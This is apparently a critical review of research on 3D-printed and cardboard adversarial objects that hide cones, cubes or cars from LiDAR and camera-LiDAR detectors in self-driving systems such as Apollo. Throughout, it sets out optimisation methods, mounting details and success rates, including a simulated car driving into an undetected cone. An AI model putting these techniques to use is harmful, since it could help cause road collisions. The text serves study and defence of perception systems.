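The paper gives the recording sensor as a Riegl VMX-1HA in its description of the renderer, but as a Velodyne HDL-64E with about 2,000 horizontal and 60 vertical angles in its experimental setup. The Velodyne seems more likely, because 2,000 directions per turn are 0.18 degrees apart, close to the 0.1728 degrees in Velodyne's data sheet. The road test used an HDL-64E, so if the simulated beams came from the Riegl, the printed object was scanned on the road with a beam pattern that its designers had not simulated.

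### Where the gradient stops

Ray casting gives the optimiser a gradient for most small movements of the vertices, but Apollo's grid blocks it.

Suppose a cell contains six points. If one of them moves by a centimetre and stays in the cell, the count is still six, so the gradient is zero. If the point crosses the edge of the cell, the count jumps to five, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. The greatest height causes a similar problem because it depends only on the highest point. Moving any other point slightly, or moving the highest one sideways within the cell, doesn't change it.

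For the optimisation, Cao and colleagues replaced these calculations with smooth stand-ins, which they call proxy functions. They divided the grid into layers by height and let each point contribute a fraction of itself to the eight nearest cells. Written out in full, the soft count of a cell c is

$$G_c = \sum_i (1-|u_i-u_c|)\,(1-|v_i-v_c|)\,(1-|w_i-w_c|)$$

where (u_c, v_c, w_c) is the centre of the cell and (u_i, v_i, w_i) is the position of point i, both measured in cell widths. The sum runs over the points less than one cell width from the centre along each axis. Looking at one axis only, a point that lies a tenth of a cell width inside the edge adds 0.6 to its own cell and 0.4 to the neighbour. If it moves slightly, both numbers change slightly, and the optimiser has a gradient to follow.

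The heights are also computed from the soft counts. The mean height is the average of the layers' heights, weighted by their soft counts, and the greatest height is that of the highest layer with a soft count above zero. Checking whether a count is above zero creates another jump. Cao and colleagues keep this check when they compute the output, but replace it with the soft count when they compute the gradient.

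### A gap before anyone prints anything

The network now receives numbers that differ from Apollo's. A cell that should contain one point may contain 0.6 of a point, and the empty cell next to it 0.4. Under the formulas, even a tiny fraction marks an empty cell as occupied and gives it a height. Cao and colleagues found that these differences changed the network's predictions and made objects harder to transfer to the real software. An object could therefore succeed against the stand-ins but fail against Apollo, even without errors from fabrication or sensing.

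To narrow the gap, they replaced the linear weights with a steep S-shaped curve based on the hyperbolic tangent, with a steepness of 20. Along one axis, a weight of this kind is

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh 20x\right)$$

where x is the point's distance inside the edge of the cell, in cell widths. The closer match has a price:

| Distance inside the edge | True count | Linear weight | Steep weight | Gradient, linear | Gradient, steep |
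|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.000005 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1 | 8.6 |

The steep curve gives nearly the right count except close to the edge, but its gradient almost vanishes in the middle of the cell, which is the problem the stand-ins were meant to solve. Cao and colleagues therefore also describe blending an even steeper curve with a linear term, and a setting that balances accuracy against usable gradients.

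In the paper's maps of the point counts and of the network's objectness, errors are much smaller with the steep curve than with the linear weights. The researchers also ran finished designs through Apollo. Neither the stand-in model nor Apollo detected the object at any of five listed angles between −10 and 10 degrees or at any of nine positions.

This is good evidence that the stand-ins were accurate enough for these designs. But all 14 comparisons involve successful attacks, so they don't show whether the two versions would also give the same result for an object that goes undetected at only some poses.

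The cell grouping in step 5 also has no useful gradient, so the attack bypasses it and works directly on the network's output. When the goal is to hide the object, the first term of the loss is the positiveness of the cells within the object's box. A second term penalises vertices that move far from the starting shape or in a different direction from their neighbours. This second term is zero for an unchanged cube, whereas Tu and colleagues' smoothness penalty applies to the shape itself and would penalise the cube's corners.

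### One object for many poses

A placement error of a few centimetres changes where the beams hit the object and moves some of the points into different cells of Apollo's grid.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, introduced by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They attacked an image classifier by changing an object's colours but not its shape. At each step, the computer samples random viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions, renders the object under each combination, and follows the average gradient, so a change that helps from only one viewpoint has little effect on the average.

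Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photos and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. In simulation, 200 designs had averaged a success rate of 83%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can model every physical effect, so their method relies on an approximate range of conditions, which included camera noise and errors in the printed colours. A wider range usually requires a larger change to the object.

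LiDAR-Adv applies the idea to position and orientation:

$$\min_{M}\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathcal{L}\big(f,\,G(P,M,t)\big) + \lambda\,\phi(M)$$

The symbols mean the same as in Cheng and colleagues' general form, except that T is a fixed set of poses and φ is the penalty on moved vertices. This version averages over poses in a recorded scene P, rather than over scenes as theirs does. T contained 45 poses, combining nine positions spaced 50 cm apart on a square grid with five orientations up to 5 degrees either way.

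The 50 cm spacing barely changes how the object lines up with Apollo's cells, because 50 cm is 2.13 cell widths. Along each axis, the three positions cover only about 6 cm of the 23 cm over which the alignment can vary. The set also leaves out errors in the printed shape, range noise and missing returns. Averaging over poses can compensate for placement errors, but an object that passes this test may still be sensitive to the other three.

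### Results in software

Cao and colleagues first tried to hide objects of two sizes, starting from a cube, and tested each object at 45 poses. They compared their gradient method with a black-box evolutionary search similar to the one Tu and colleagues used.

| Method | 50 cm object | 75 cm object |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary search | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

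The larger object was harder to hide with both methods. At the same distance it receives about 2.25 times as many points and covers more cells, so the attack must suppress more evidence. The evolutionary search came fairly close to the gradient method, which suggests that much of the weakness was easy to find even without access to the network's parameters. Its objects were rougher, though, which makes them harder to print accurately.

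The objects optimised over many poses did better. The study gives two sets of figures for them, under identical labels:

| Test | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Poses used in the optimisation | 41 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| New positions, 0 to 50 cm away | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| New positions, 50 to 100 cm away | 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| New orientations, up to 5 degrees | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
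| New orientations, up to 10 degrees | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The 96% rate at new nearby positions suggests that the uneven coverage of Apollo's cells did little harm. The rate dropped by only five or six percentage points beyond 50 cm. Cao and colleagues note that some results were better at new poses than at the poses used for optimisation, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially in the groups of ten.

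LiDAR-Adv also tested attacks meant to make Apollo assign the wrong label to an object, for example by reporting a cube-sized object as a pedestrian. The attacks succeeded in 12 of 16 cases (75%) across four starting shapes and four target labels. They were tested only in software.

### The road test

For the physical test, Cao and colleagues printed one of the multi-pose objects and placed it on a road. They drove past it in a car with an HDL-64E and dashboard cameras, and ran Apollo's LiDAR module on the recorded scans. They then repeated the procedure with a plain box of the same size in the same place.

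Apollo did not detect the printed object in any of the 36 frames around the target position, but it detected the box in 12 of 18 frames. The box result strengthens the evidence because it shows that Apollo could detect an object of that size there with that sensor. Taken at face value, the attack succeeded more often on the road than in simulation, where its success rate was 91% to 96% at the poses used in the optimisation.

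The frames came from very few passes, perhaps only one for each object. At ten scans a second, 36 frames last 3.6 seconds, and a car moving at 10 km/h travels 28 cm between scans. Neighbouring frames therefore show almost the same view, and 36 of them provide much less evidence than 36 independent trials. If the object was in a favourable position, that helped in every frame. Repeating the drive with the object turned slightly would have tested whether the attack tolerated small placement errors, which the optimisation was meant to handle. A second print, optimised for a single pose, would have shown whether averaging over poses mattered.

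Cao and colleagues report that the different frame counts also reflect a difference in speed. If both counts cover the same stretch of road, the car passed the printed object about half as fast as it passed the box.

Testing "around the target position" also does not cover a whole approach. As a car approaches an object 3 m to the side of its path, the viewing angle grows from 11 degrees at 15 m ahead to 31 degrees at 5 m, and the object receives about seven times as many points. The unseen poses in the software tests varied by at most a metre and 10 degrees. A real car has many chances to detect the object from outside this range, and one early detection may be enough to slow it down.

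The box result is also a reason for caution about the simulation. Apollo detected the original cube in software but missed a plain box in six of 18 frames on the road, so some of the difficulty did not come from the adversarial design. The simulated object had no range noise or missing returns, and either could make any small object harder to detect. The printed object scored 100%, but its advantage over the box, though large, was 67 percentage points.

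If a box appears in two thirds of the frames, Apollo's tracker may still register it as a continuous obstacle, but it cannot start a track for an object the detector never finds. But the test covered only the LiDAR module, and Apollo also combines that module's output with radar.

Five years later, *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) still described deceiving LiDAR detectors in the physical world as challenging. That is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on the road, unless favourable conditions or an easy target contributed a lot to the score.

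Apollo may also have been poor at recognising irregular shapes in general, which a box control cannot rule out. Two of its eight inputs depend on intensity, so a difference in surface material between the print and the box could also have affected the result. An unoptimised irregular object of the same size, printed in the same material, would have separated these effects from the adversarial design.

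## Car-mounted objects and the sparse beams that miss their shape

The printed object in LiDAR-Adv hid only itself, whereas Tu and colleagues tried to hide an entire car with one object that would work on any small vehicle in any scene. When they digitally added the object to recorded scans, up to 81% of the cars went undetected, but they do not report building the object. Zhu and colleagues later tested similar designs in a driving simulator, where about half of them stopped working. They attribute this to the gaps between the laser beams.

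### A load on the roof

Tu and colleagues used the recorded drives in KITTI, which do not mark where a car's roof is, so they fitted a computer model of a car to the points from each vehicle. They took the top 20 cm of the model as the roof and placed the mesh at its centre.

Each vertex of the mesh may lie up to 70 cm from the centre along the car's length and width and up to 50 cm from it vertically, so the object can measure 1.4 m by 1.4 m by 1 m. Cheng and colleagues, who re-tested the method with the same limits, also treat the 70 cm as a radius.

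How many cars disappeared depended heavily on the detector. These are the success rates for objects optimised against the detector in question, with boxes compared from above:

| Detector | What it computes from the points | Cars hidden |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, density version | a weighted count of the points near each cell | 80.9% |
| PIXOR | whether each cell contains a point | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | features of vertical columns | 57.5% |
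| PointRCNN | features of the raw points | 32.3% |

PointRCNN proposes a box for every point. Tu and colleagues suspect that this gives a nearby car so many proposals that the object cannot suppress them all. Their map of success by location fits this idea, since the success rate against PointRCNN was almost zero near the sensor and rose with distance. The nearest cars were the easiest to hide from the density version of PIXOR but the hardest to hide from the ordinary version. A success rate averaged over all of KITTI therefore predicts poorly the chance of hiding a car 15 m ahead.

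An object could also lose much of its effect when the detector changed. Objects optimised against PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars, although objects optimised against PointPillars hid 54.9% from PIXOR. The researchers also trained two copies of PIXOR that differed only in their random starting values. With the same scans and mesh, an object designed for the first copy hid 77.3% of cars from that copy but only 53.9% from the second. An object designed for the second copy lost none of its effect when tested on the first.

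### How much the shape contributes

As a control, Tu and colleagues put the original sphere on the car roofs, at the same size as the adversarial mesh. It had little effect on the density version of PIXOR, so most of the attack's success against that detector came from the mesh's shape. Against PV-RCNN, however, Cheng and colleagues found that a plain sphere was more effective than the optimised mesh.

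Everyday roof loads fell in between. Tu and colleagues tested digital models of six objects before and after optimisation, allowing each vertex to move by at most 3 cm so that the object stayed recognisable:

| Object | Cars hidden before | Cars hidden after |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
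| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The couch's success rate almost tripled. Some of this may be due to placement, since the optimiser could also rotate the objects freely and shift them by up to 10 cm. If most of it is due to the 3 cm changes in shape, the effect could easily disappear with a real sensor. Laser Focus World's *Lidar sensor from RoboSense offers 100 m measurement range* (2017) gives an accuracy of 2 cm for the RS-LiDAR-16, a sensor for autonomous vehicles, and errors of that size are nearly as large as the changes.

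Detectors may also have been vulnerable because their training data rarely included objects on car roofs. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on scenes with random shapes added to the cars, then optimised a new object against the retrained version. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, while the detector's average precision on ordinary scenes stayed about the same (74.4 before, 74.9 after). A manufacturer whose training data includes plenty of roof boxes and bicycles might already have much of this protection.

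### Too large and too tangled to print

Tu and colleagues write that an attacker could 3D-print the mesh and put it on any vehicle, but size is the first obstacle. Zhu and colleagues found a $29,999 printer that can make objects up to about 60 by 58 by 38 cm. The box that limits the rooftop mesh has about 15 times that volume, so a full-size object would have to be printed in many pieces, each with its own errors at the joints.

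*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a study of attacks on combined sensors, got around the size limit in one experiment by scanning a printed object and then scaling up the recorded points to real-world size. The experiment used a real sensor and a real print, but it left out any problems that come from making the object at full size and mounting it.

Flaws in an object's surface can also prevent it from being printed. Zhu and colleagues checked a design made largely by the rooftop method in PreForm, a commercial program that tests whether a mesh is printable, and it failed. The surface was not watertight, meaning it did not enclose a definite volume, and its self-intersection ratio was 1,987.5%. They define this ratio as the share of triangles that cut through others, which cannot exceed 100%. The figure therefore probably counts crossings, about 20 for each triangle. A ray caster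 can still use such a mesh because it only needs the first triangle that each ray meets. But the mesh has no clear inside or outside, so it does not specify where a printer should put material.

### Between the vertices

Zhu and colleagues found that the point clouds a LiDAR recorded often differed a lot from the ones their designs were supposed to produce. They give two reasons. The optimiser stores its design in the positions of the vertices, while most real beams hit the faces between them. Also, a beam that lands slightly off target on a jagged surface can return a very different distance.

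Their first reason fits the original rooftop method poorly, because Tu and colleagues' ray caster already gave the detector points on the object's faces during the optimisation. Zhu and colleagues describe a renderer that builds its point cloud from selected vertices. They use it to work out which vertices matter, but do not state whether they also used it to check that the designs worked digitally. If they did, part of the later drop came from replacing vertices with the points where beams actually hit the object, and better ray casting could have made that correction in simulation.

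The second reason applies whichever renderer the designer uses, and a little geometry shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a beam moves a distance δ across a flat facet, measured at right angles to the beam, and the facet is tilted along that direction. The recorded range then changes by about

$$\Delta r \approx \delta \tan\alpha$$

where α is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the facet. For a 5 cm shift, the change is under 1 cm on a facet tilted by 10 degrees, 5 cm at 45 degrees and 19 cm at 75 degrees. If the beam crosses the edge of a spike, the range jumps to that of whatever lies behind.

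Shifts of this size occur constantly in traffic. A beam aimed 3 degrees below the horizontal hits an upright surface 5 cm higher for every metre the sensor approaches. The scan lines of a 64-laser sensor are about 10 cm apart at 15 m, so two metres of driving moves each line by about one full gap. An object that works only when the lines fall at certain heights would therefore work intermittently as the car behind it closes in.

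Zhu and colleagues also tested the claim about jagged surfaces with a real LiDAR. They stood a plastic figurine on a desk, moved the sensor back and forth, and saw large differences in the recorded points. With a plain box in the same place, the differences were minimal. The researchers give pictures but no measurements, and neither object was adversarial. The test therefore supports the claim but doesn't show how much jagged surfaces contribute to an attack's failure.

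### Why flat facets help

Zhu and colleagues' AE-Morpher does not change the optimisation but reshapes the finished object. It turns the parts of the design that affect the detector into flat facets facing the traffic behind. On such a facet α is close to zero, so a beam returns almost the same distance wherever it lands. AE-Morpher removes the parts that contributed little, which also makes the object smaller.

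The facets should also tolerate some change of viewing angle. From a car in the next lane, they are viewed at a horizontal angle, so a horizontal shift changes the range. But they still don't slope vertically, which is the direction where the gaps between beams are larger.

LiDAR-Adv averages over poses to find a design that still works when the recorded points change, whereas AE-Morpher reshapes the object to make the points change less. The two approaches can be combined, but a reshaped object can only be as effective as the point cloud it reproduces. If that point cloud fools only one detector, flat facets will not help against others.

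### Two hundred objects in a simulator

For their main test, Zhu and colleagues generated 200 objects against PointPillars and 200 against PointRCNN. All 400 worked digitally at 15 m, which the researchers give as the braking distance at 50 km/h. They then attached each object to the back of a car in the SVL Simulator, a driving simulator whose active development LG suspended at the start of 2022. A simulated 64-laser sensor scanned the car from four distances, and the detectors processed the exported scans.

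The table shows the percentage of objects that still hid the car, before and after reshaping:

| Distance | PointPillars, original | PointPillars, reshaped | PointRCNN, original | PointRCNN, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46.5 | 51.5 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| 14 m | 45.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| 15 m | 46.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| 16 m | 34.5 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 50.5 |

The paper once describes the 15 m result as a physical-world test, but all of these figures come from the simulator. Roughly half of the original designs therefore failed in simulation, before any physical test. In a second batch of 100 objects, reshaping raised the success rate from 45% to 83%, so the gain at the best distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

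The starting rate is 100% because Zhu and colleagues kept only designs that had passed the digital test. Some of those will have passed narrowly, and almost any change of conditions would make a few fail. The study also has no results for designs that failed digitally. Some of these might have worked in the simulator, and without those results nobody can calculate how well the digital score separates objects that work there from those that don't.

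Reshaping helped most near the distance the objects were designed for. Against PointPillars, the success rate of the reshaped objects fell from 84% at 15 m to 41% at 16 m. At 10 m and 16 m, the gains from reshaping were only 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If flat facets had removed most of the sensitivity to where the beams land, a change of one metre should have mattered much less. Perhaps the facets fixed the range at each hit, but the number of scan lines on each facet and on the car still varied with distance.

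Another experiment suggests that the reshaped objects depend on fairly fine geometry. When the researchers smoothed the recorded points before passing them to PointPillars, the success rate fell from 84% to 22.5%. Using smoothing as a defence would also make ordinary detection worse, since it lowered average precision from 86.6 to 80.8 for ordinary cars and from 81.9 to 62.9 for cyclists. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, have since worked on defences fast enough to use while driving.

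### Approaching from behind and from the next lane

A following car sees the object from a continuously changing distance. To test this, Zhu and colleagues connected the simulator to version 7.0 of Apollo, whose detector is based on PointPillars, and drove towards the target until the cars were 2 m apart. The success rate is the percentage of frames in which Apollo missed the target car. The averages for five objects in each setting are:

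| Starting distance | Same lane, original | Same lane, reshaped | Next lane, original | Next lane, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 59 | 98 | 61 | 85 |
| 15 m | 66 | 88 | 59 | 83 |
| 20 m | 71 | 86 | 61 | 85 |

When the car approached in the next lane, the viewing angle started at 19 degrees from 10 m, 13 degrees from 15 m and 10 degrees from 20 m, and it widened as the car drew closer. The reshaped objects lost little effectiveness in that lane, except when the approach started at 10 m.

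The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 38.64%. That is the gain in percentage points for the 10 m approach in the same lane; from 15 m it was 21.8 points and from 20 m it was 15.7. All three approaches end with the same eight metres, so it is possible to estimate where the gain arose. If the frames are evenly spaced and each run would have gone the same way over the stretch it shares with the others, the same-lane averages imply these rates:

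| Distance to the target car | Original | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 m | 81% | 81% |
| 10 to 15 m | 78% | 73% |
| 2 to 10 m | 59% | 98% |

On this estimate, all of the gain in the same lane came within the last 10 m, where a car travelling at 50 km/h could no longer stop in time even if it detected the target. The original objects already hid the car most of the time at the distances that matter for braking. In the 200 stationary tests, by contrast, reshaping helped at 14 and 15 m. The researchers do not explain how they chose the five objects, and if they picked effective ones, these may not behave like a typical object.

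The original objects may have succeeded partly because they were large. Seen from behind, they covered 2.4 to 3.5 square metres, whereas the limits that Tu and colleagues set allow at most 1.4. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high covers 2.7 square metres. An object this large, mounted on the back of a car, blocks many of the beams that would otherwise hit the car, so it could hide the car regardless of the object's shape. The study reports no simulator test with a plain panel of the same area, which would have shown how much of the effect came from blocking beams alone.

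The reshaped objects covered only 0.7 to 1.0 square metres, so their success is harder to explain by their simply covering the car. They achieved the same rate beyond 10 m with about a third of the area, which is arguably more impressive than the improvement at close range. Zhu and colleagues report that they could not achieve this directly, because objects optimised under a tight limit on area failed to fool the detector. A reshaped object shrunk to about 17% of the area of the car's back still hid the car in 80.7% of frames from directly behind and 68.9% from the next lane.

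### Cardboard in front of a real sensor

The reshaped mesh passed PreForm's check, was watertight and had no self-intersections. For the physical tests, however, Zhu and colleagues cut the object from cardboard for less than $15 instead of printing it. This avoided the size limit of printing, but the tests provide no evidence about how accurately a printer would reproduce the shape.

The researchers ran one test at night and one by day, both with an RS-LiDAR-16. At night, they put the object on the roof of a Toyota Levin and moved the sensor slowly towards the car from about 12 m away. PointPillars, running on the recorded scans, missed the car in 71.4% of cases. When they replaced the object with ordinary cardboard, the detector found the car consistently.

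For the daytime test, they used a different car, an Aion S, and put the object on the boot lid. The success rate from 12 m to 3 m was 80.8%. They suggest that taller facets may have caused the improvement, but the car, the lighting and the mounting position had also changed. They report no separate daytime result for plain cardboard.

The cardboard control makes it unlikely that just any sheet of material in that place would have hidden the Levin. The reliability of the percentages is harder to judge because the paper does not give the number of objects, approaches or frames. A rate of 71.4% could mean five frames out of seven or 85 out of 119. The abstract calls it an average over a 12 m approach, which seems to mean an average over frames rather than over several objects. Neighbouring frames are also far from independent trials, as in LiDAR-Adv's road test.

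The sensor was far coarser than the simulated one. According to Génération Robots' *A 3D LiDAR compatible with Unitree robot dogs*, the RS-LiDAR-16 has 16 lines, on average 2 degrees apart. At 12 m the lines are 42 cm apart, so a car 1.5 m high gets three or four of them, compared with about 18 from a 64-laser sensor. The lines are as close together as the 64-laser sensor's are at 15 m only when the car is about 3 m away. At the start of the approach, whole facets of the object could lie between two lines, which weakens the attack, but the detector also had much less evidence of the car, which helps it.

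The simulated and physical rates are hard to compare. The closest simulated figures are the reshaped objects' averages in the same lane, 98% from 10 m and 88% from 15 m. Both are higher than either physical result, by 7 to 27 percentage points, but the real tests had a quarter as many laser lines, a different mounting position and a detector running outside Apollo. No simulated test matches those conditions, so the difference doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

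Zhu and colleagues offer three explanations for the lower rates:

- Tape could not hold the object in the best position.
- The sensor had fewer lines.
- The real surroundings were larger and busier, with about 450,000 points compared with 7,000 in the simulator.

The first two are plausible. The last depends on a doubtful comparison, because the RS-LiDAR-16 records 320,000 points a second, according to Laser Focus World, or 32,000 per turn at ten turns a second. At that rate, 450,000 points would take about 14 turns.

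Repeating the simulation with 16 lines and the object on the roof would have removed two of the differences between the simulated and physical tests. The physical tests show that a reshaped object can hide a car from a real sensor for much of a slow approach. They did not include the original, jagged design, so the evidence that reshaping made the object work better comes entirely from the simulator.

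## MSF-ADV, printed objects against combined camera and LiDAR perception

An object that a LiDAR system fails to detect may still be visible to the car's camera. Cao and Xiao, who had worked on LiDAR-Adv, and other researchers tried to make one printed object that would go undetected by both. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* describes their method, MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion). As in LiDAR-Adv, the object stands on the road, and the attack conceals only that object. In a driving simulator, a car hit the adversarial traffic cone in every run. No test put a printed object in front of a car that was driving itself.

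### One shape for two sensors

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes two ways of combining sensor data. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then compares the results, for example by projecting each LiDAR box into the camera image and checking whether it overlaps a camera box.

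Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two driving systems that MSF-ADV targets, use late fusion with hand-written rules. A rule may accept an obstacle that only one sensor detects, so an object has to evade both the camera and LiDAR detectors at once to defeat every possible rule.

Most earlier attacks could target only the camera or only the LiDAR. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects the distances that a LiDAR measures, and nobody had worked out what spoofing lasers would do to a camera-based detector. An object's shape affects both sensors. A dent changes some of the distances the LiDAR measures, as well as the shading and outline in the camera image. But a dent that confuses one detector may not affect the other.

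The MSF-ADV researchers therefore render each candidate mesh twice, into a recorded scan and into a photograph of the same scene. The measured positions of the two sensors on the car keep the renderings consistent. In simplified notation, the optimiser solves

$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[s_L(t(M)) + s_C(t(M))\right] + \lambda\,\phi(M)$$

where s_L and s_C are the confidence scores that the LiDAR and camera detectors give the object. The average over random shifts and rotations t and the smoothness penalty φ work much as in LiDAR-Adv, and no vertex may move by more than 2 cm along any axis.

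The sum can fall because one detector loses the object while the other still finds it. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object.

### Results in software

The team tested three kinds of object: a cone 1 m high, a bench, and a toy car that a child can sit in. For each kind they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the combined system always detected the ordinary version. They placed the object 7 m ahead, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h). The abstract reports a success rate of over 90%, which breaks down as follows:

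| LiDAR detector | Camera detector | Cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | not tested | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | not tested | 100% | 97% |

The researchers assume an attacker who records the target road in advance, and they seem to have optimised a separate object for each scene, so these rates don't mean that one cone worked in 100 places. Objects were also less effective against other detectors, with toy cars designed for one pair of detectors escaping another pair about 75% of the time.

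Unlike LiDAR-Adv, MSF-ADV included an unoptimised irregular object as a control. Cones with random dents of a similar size escaped both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so the adversarial shape clearly mattered, at least in software. Shapes found by an evolutionary search escaped both in 9%. In LiDAR-Adv, the same kind of search came close to matching the gradient method, which suggests that the second sensor makes a working shape much harder to find by trial and error. The limit of 2 cm on each axis may also have contributed.

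The cone still succeeded in 93% of scenes under a tighter limit that let vertices move at most 1 cm along each axis, and in 76% when the limit was 0.5 cm. The range errors of a real sensor such as the RS-LiDAR-16 could hide a half-centimetre dent. The renderer has no such errors, so the 76% is weak evidence that a printed cone would work.

The researchers also moved the cone to between 5 and 35 m from the car. Both detectors missed it about 96% of the time in each of three distance ranges, compared with about 80% for a cone optimised at a single pose. AE-Morpher's objects, by contrast, lost half their effect over one metre. But the cone was never more than 10 cm to either side of the lane's centre. A small cone is also harder for any detector to pick up at 35 m, and the published rates do not subtract the cases in which the system would have missed an ordinary cone at that distance.

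Fabrication seems less of a problem here than for the rooftop objects. MSF-ADV starts from the mesh of an ordinary cone and moves its vertices only slightly, so the mesh stays watertight, and PreForm accepted every design. The smoothness penalty cut the share of triangles that intersect others from 89% to 14% without reducing the success rate.

### A cube on a road and a cone on a table

The first physical test used a full-size printed cube, 75 cm on a side, and a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E. The researchers drove the car manually around the cube and ran Apollo 2.5's LiDAR detector on the scans. The detector found the printed cube in one of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99.

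This gap is larger than in LiDAR-Adv's road test, and the box was a better control here because Apollo detected it more reliably. The frames are again not independent trials. The test did not use a camera, and the team lost access to the car before testing the cone.

The MSF-ADV researchers tested the camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road. They printed an ordinary cone and an adversarial one at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm high, and placed each at the same 20 random positions about 45 cm from the sensors. An iPhone 8 Plus took the pictures and a 16-laser Velodyne VLP-16 recorded the scans. The researchers then enlarged the point clouds to full size.

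| Detectors | Ordinary cone found | Adversarial cone missed | Missed where the ordinary cone was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5, LiDAR and camera | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Apollo 2.5 LiDAR, Apollo 5.5 camera | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 16 |

The optimisation targeted the first pair of detectors, so the second row shows that the printed shape also worked against a LiDAR detector it was not designed for.

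Enlarging the scans keeps the angles between the beams correct, since a 15 cm cone at 45 cm fills the same field of view as a 1 m cone at 3 m. It also enlarges the sensor's errors, so a range error of 1 cm becomes nearly 7 cm, more than three times the distance a vertex could move along one axis. The LiDAR probably could not have recorded the fine shape unless its errors were unusually small.

The published rates are for the camera and LiDAR combined. In its tests of defences, the paper counts an ordinary object as detected if either sensor finds it. If the same rule applies here, the camera could account for many of the 19 detections, and the LiDAR may often have missed both cones.

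Another weakness of the one physical test with both sensors is the short distance it covers. The miniature setup represents a cone 3 to 3.5 m ahead, and the researchers chose that area because the system detected the ordinary cone best there. By their figure, a car at 25 mph needs 7 m to stop, so at that speed it could not stop in time even if it detected the cone at the tested distance.

### A collision in every simulated run

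For the driving test, the researchers imported the adversarial cone's mesh into LGSVL, the simulator later called SVL, and had Apollo 5.0 drive towards it at 30 km/h on a single-lane road. Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs, but stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. In the logs, neither the camera nor the LiDAR detector found the adversarial cone in any frame.

The runs differed only slightly, in the car's path and in message delays, so they show that the result was repeatable in one scene but not how often it would occur on other roads or in other light.

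The three tests cover different links in the chain:

| Link | Cube on the road | Miniature cone | Driving simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | real, full size | real, 1:6.67 | simulated |
| LiDAR | real | real, scan enlarged | simulated |
| Camera | none | real | simulated |
| Approach | real, human driver | none | simulated |
| Braking decision | none | none | Apollo's real software |
| Collision | none | none | simulated |

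Every step of the attack except the collision was carried out physically in at least one test, but the tests used different objects, sensors and software versions, so their success rates can't be multiplied to get the chance of a real crash. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the attack on a real autonomous vehicle, and give cost and safety as the reasons.

### When fusion protects and when it doesn't

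MSF-ADV also left open what would happen with learned fusion, in which a neural network decides how to combine the sensors. Hand-written rules can let data from an unaffected sensor override data from a deceived one, but a network isn't guaranteed to do this. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on five learned camera-LiDAR systems through the camera alone, which cut their mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* reports an attack through LiDAR alone, in which a few added points above a car made a fusion model miss the car although the image was unchanged. The attack was digital, but the added points were where an object on the car's roof would produce them.

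An object designed for LiDAR alone may therefore fail against Apollo's rules but still work against a learned system. Whether fusion stops such an object from transferring depends on how the software weighs the sensors, and is hard to predict from the number of sensors alone.

Adding radar doesn't necessarily prevent these attacks either. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked LiDAR, camera and radar with one type of object. They report that two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from the perception system of a real test car. This is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone, though hiding a vehicle from perception doesn't by itself show that the car would hit it.

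### From a missed frame to a crash

The tracker in driving software starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row, so a single missed detection does not remove a tracked obstacle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings of four detections and six misses for Apollo, three and five for Autoware.AI, and four and 40 for a tracker from the research literature.

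If each frame has an independent chance q of a miss, the chance of missing R particular frames in a row is q^R:

| Misses per frame | 6 in a row | 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

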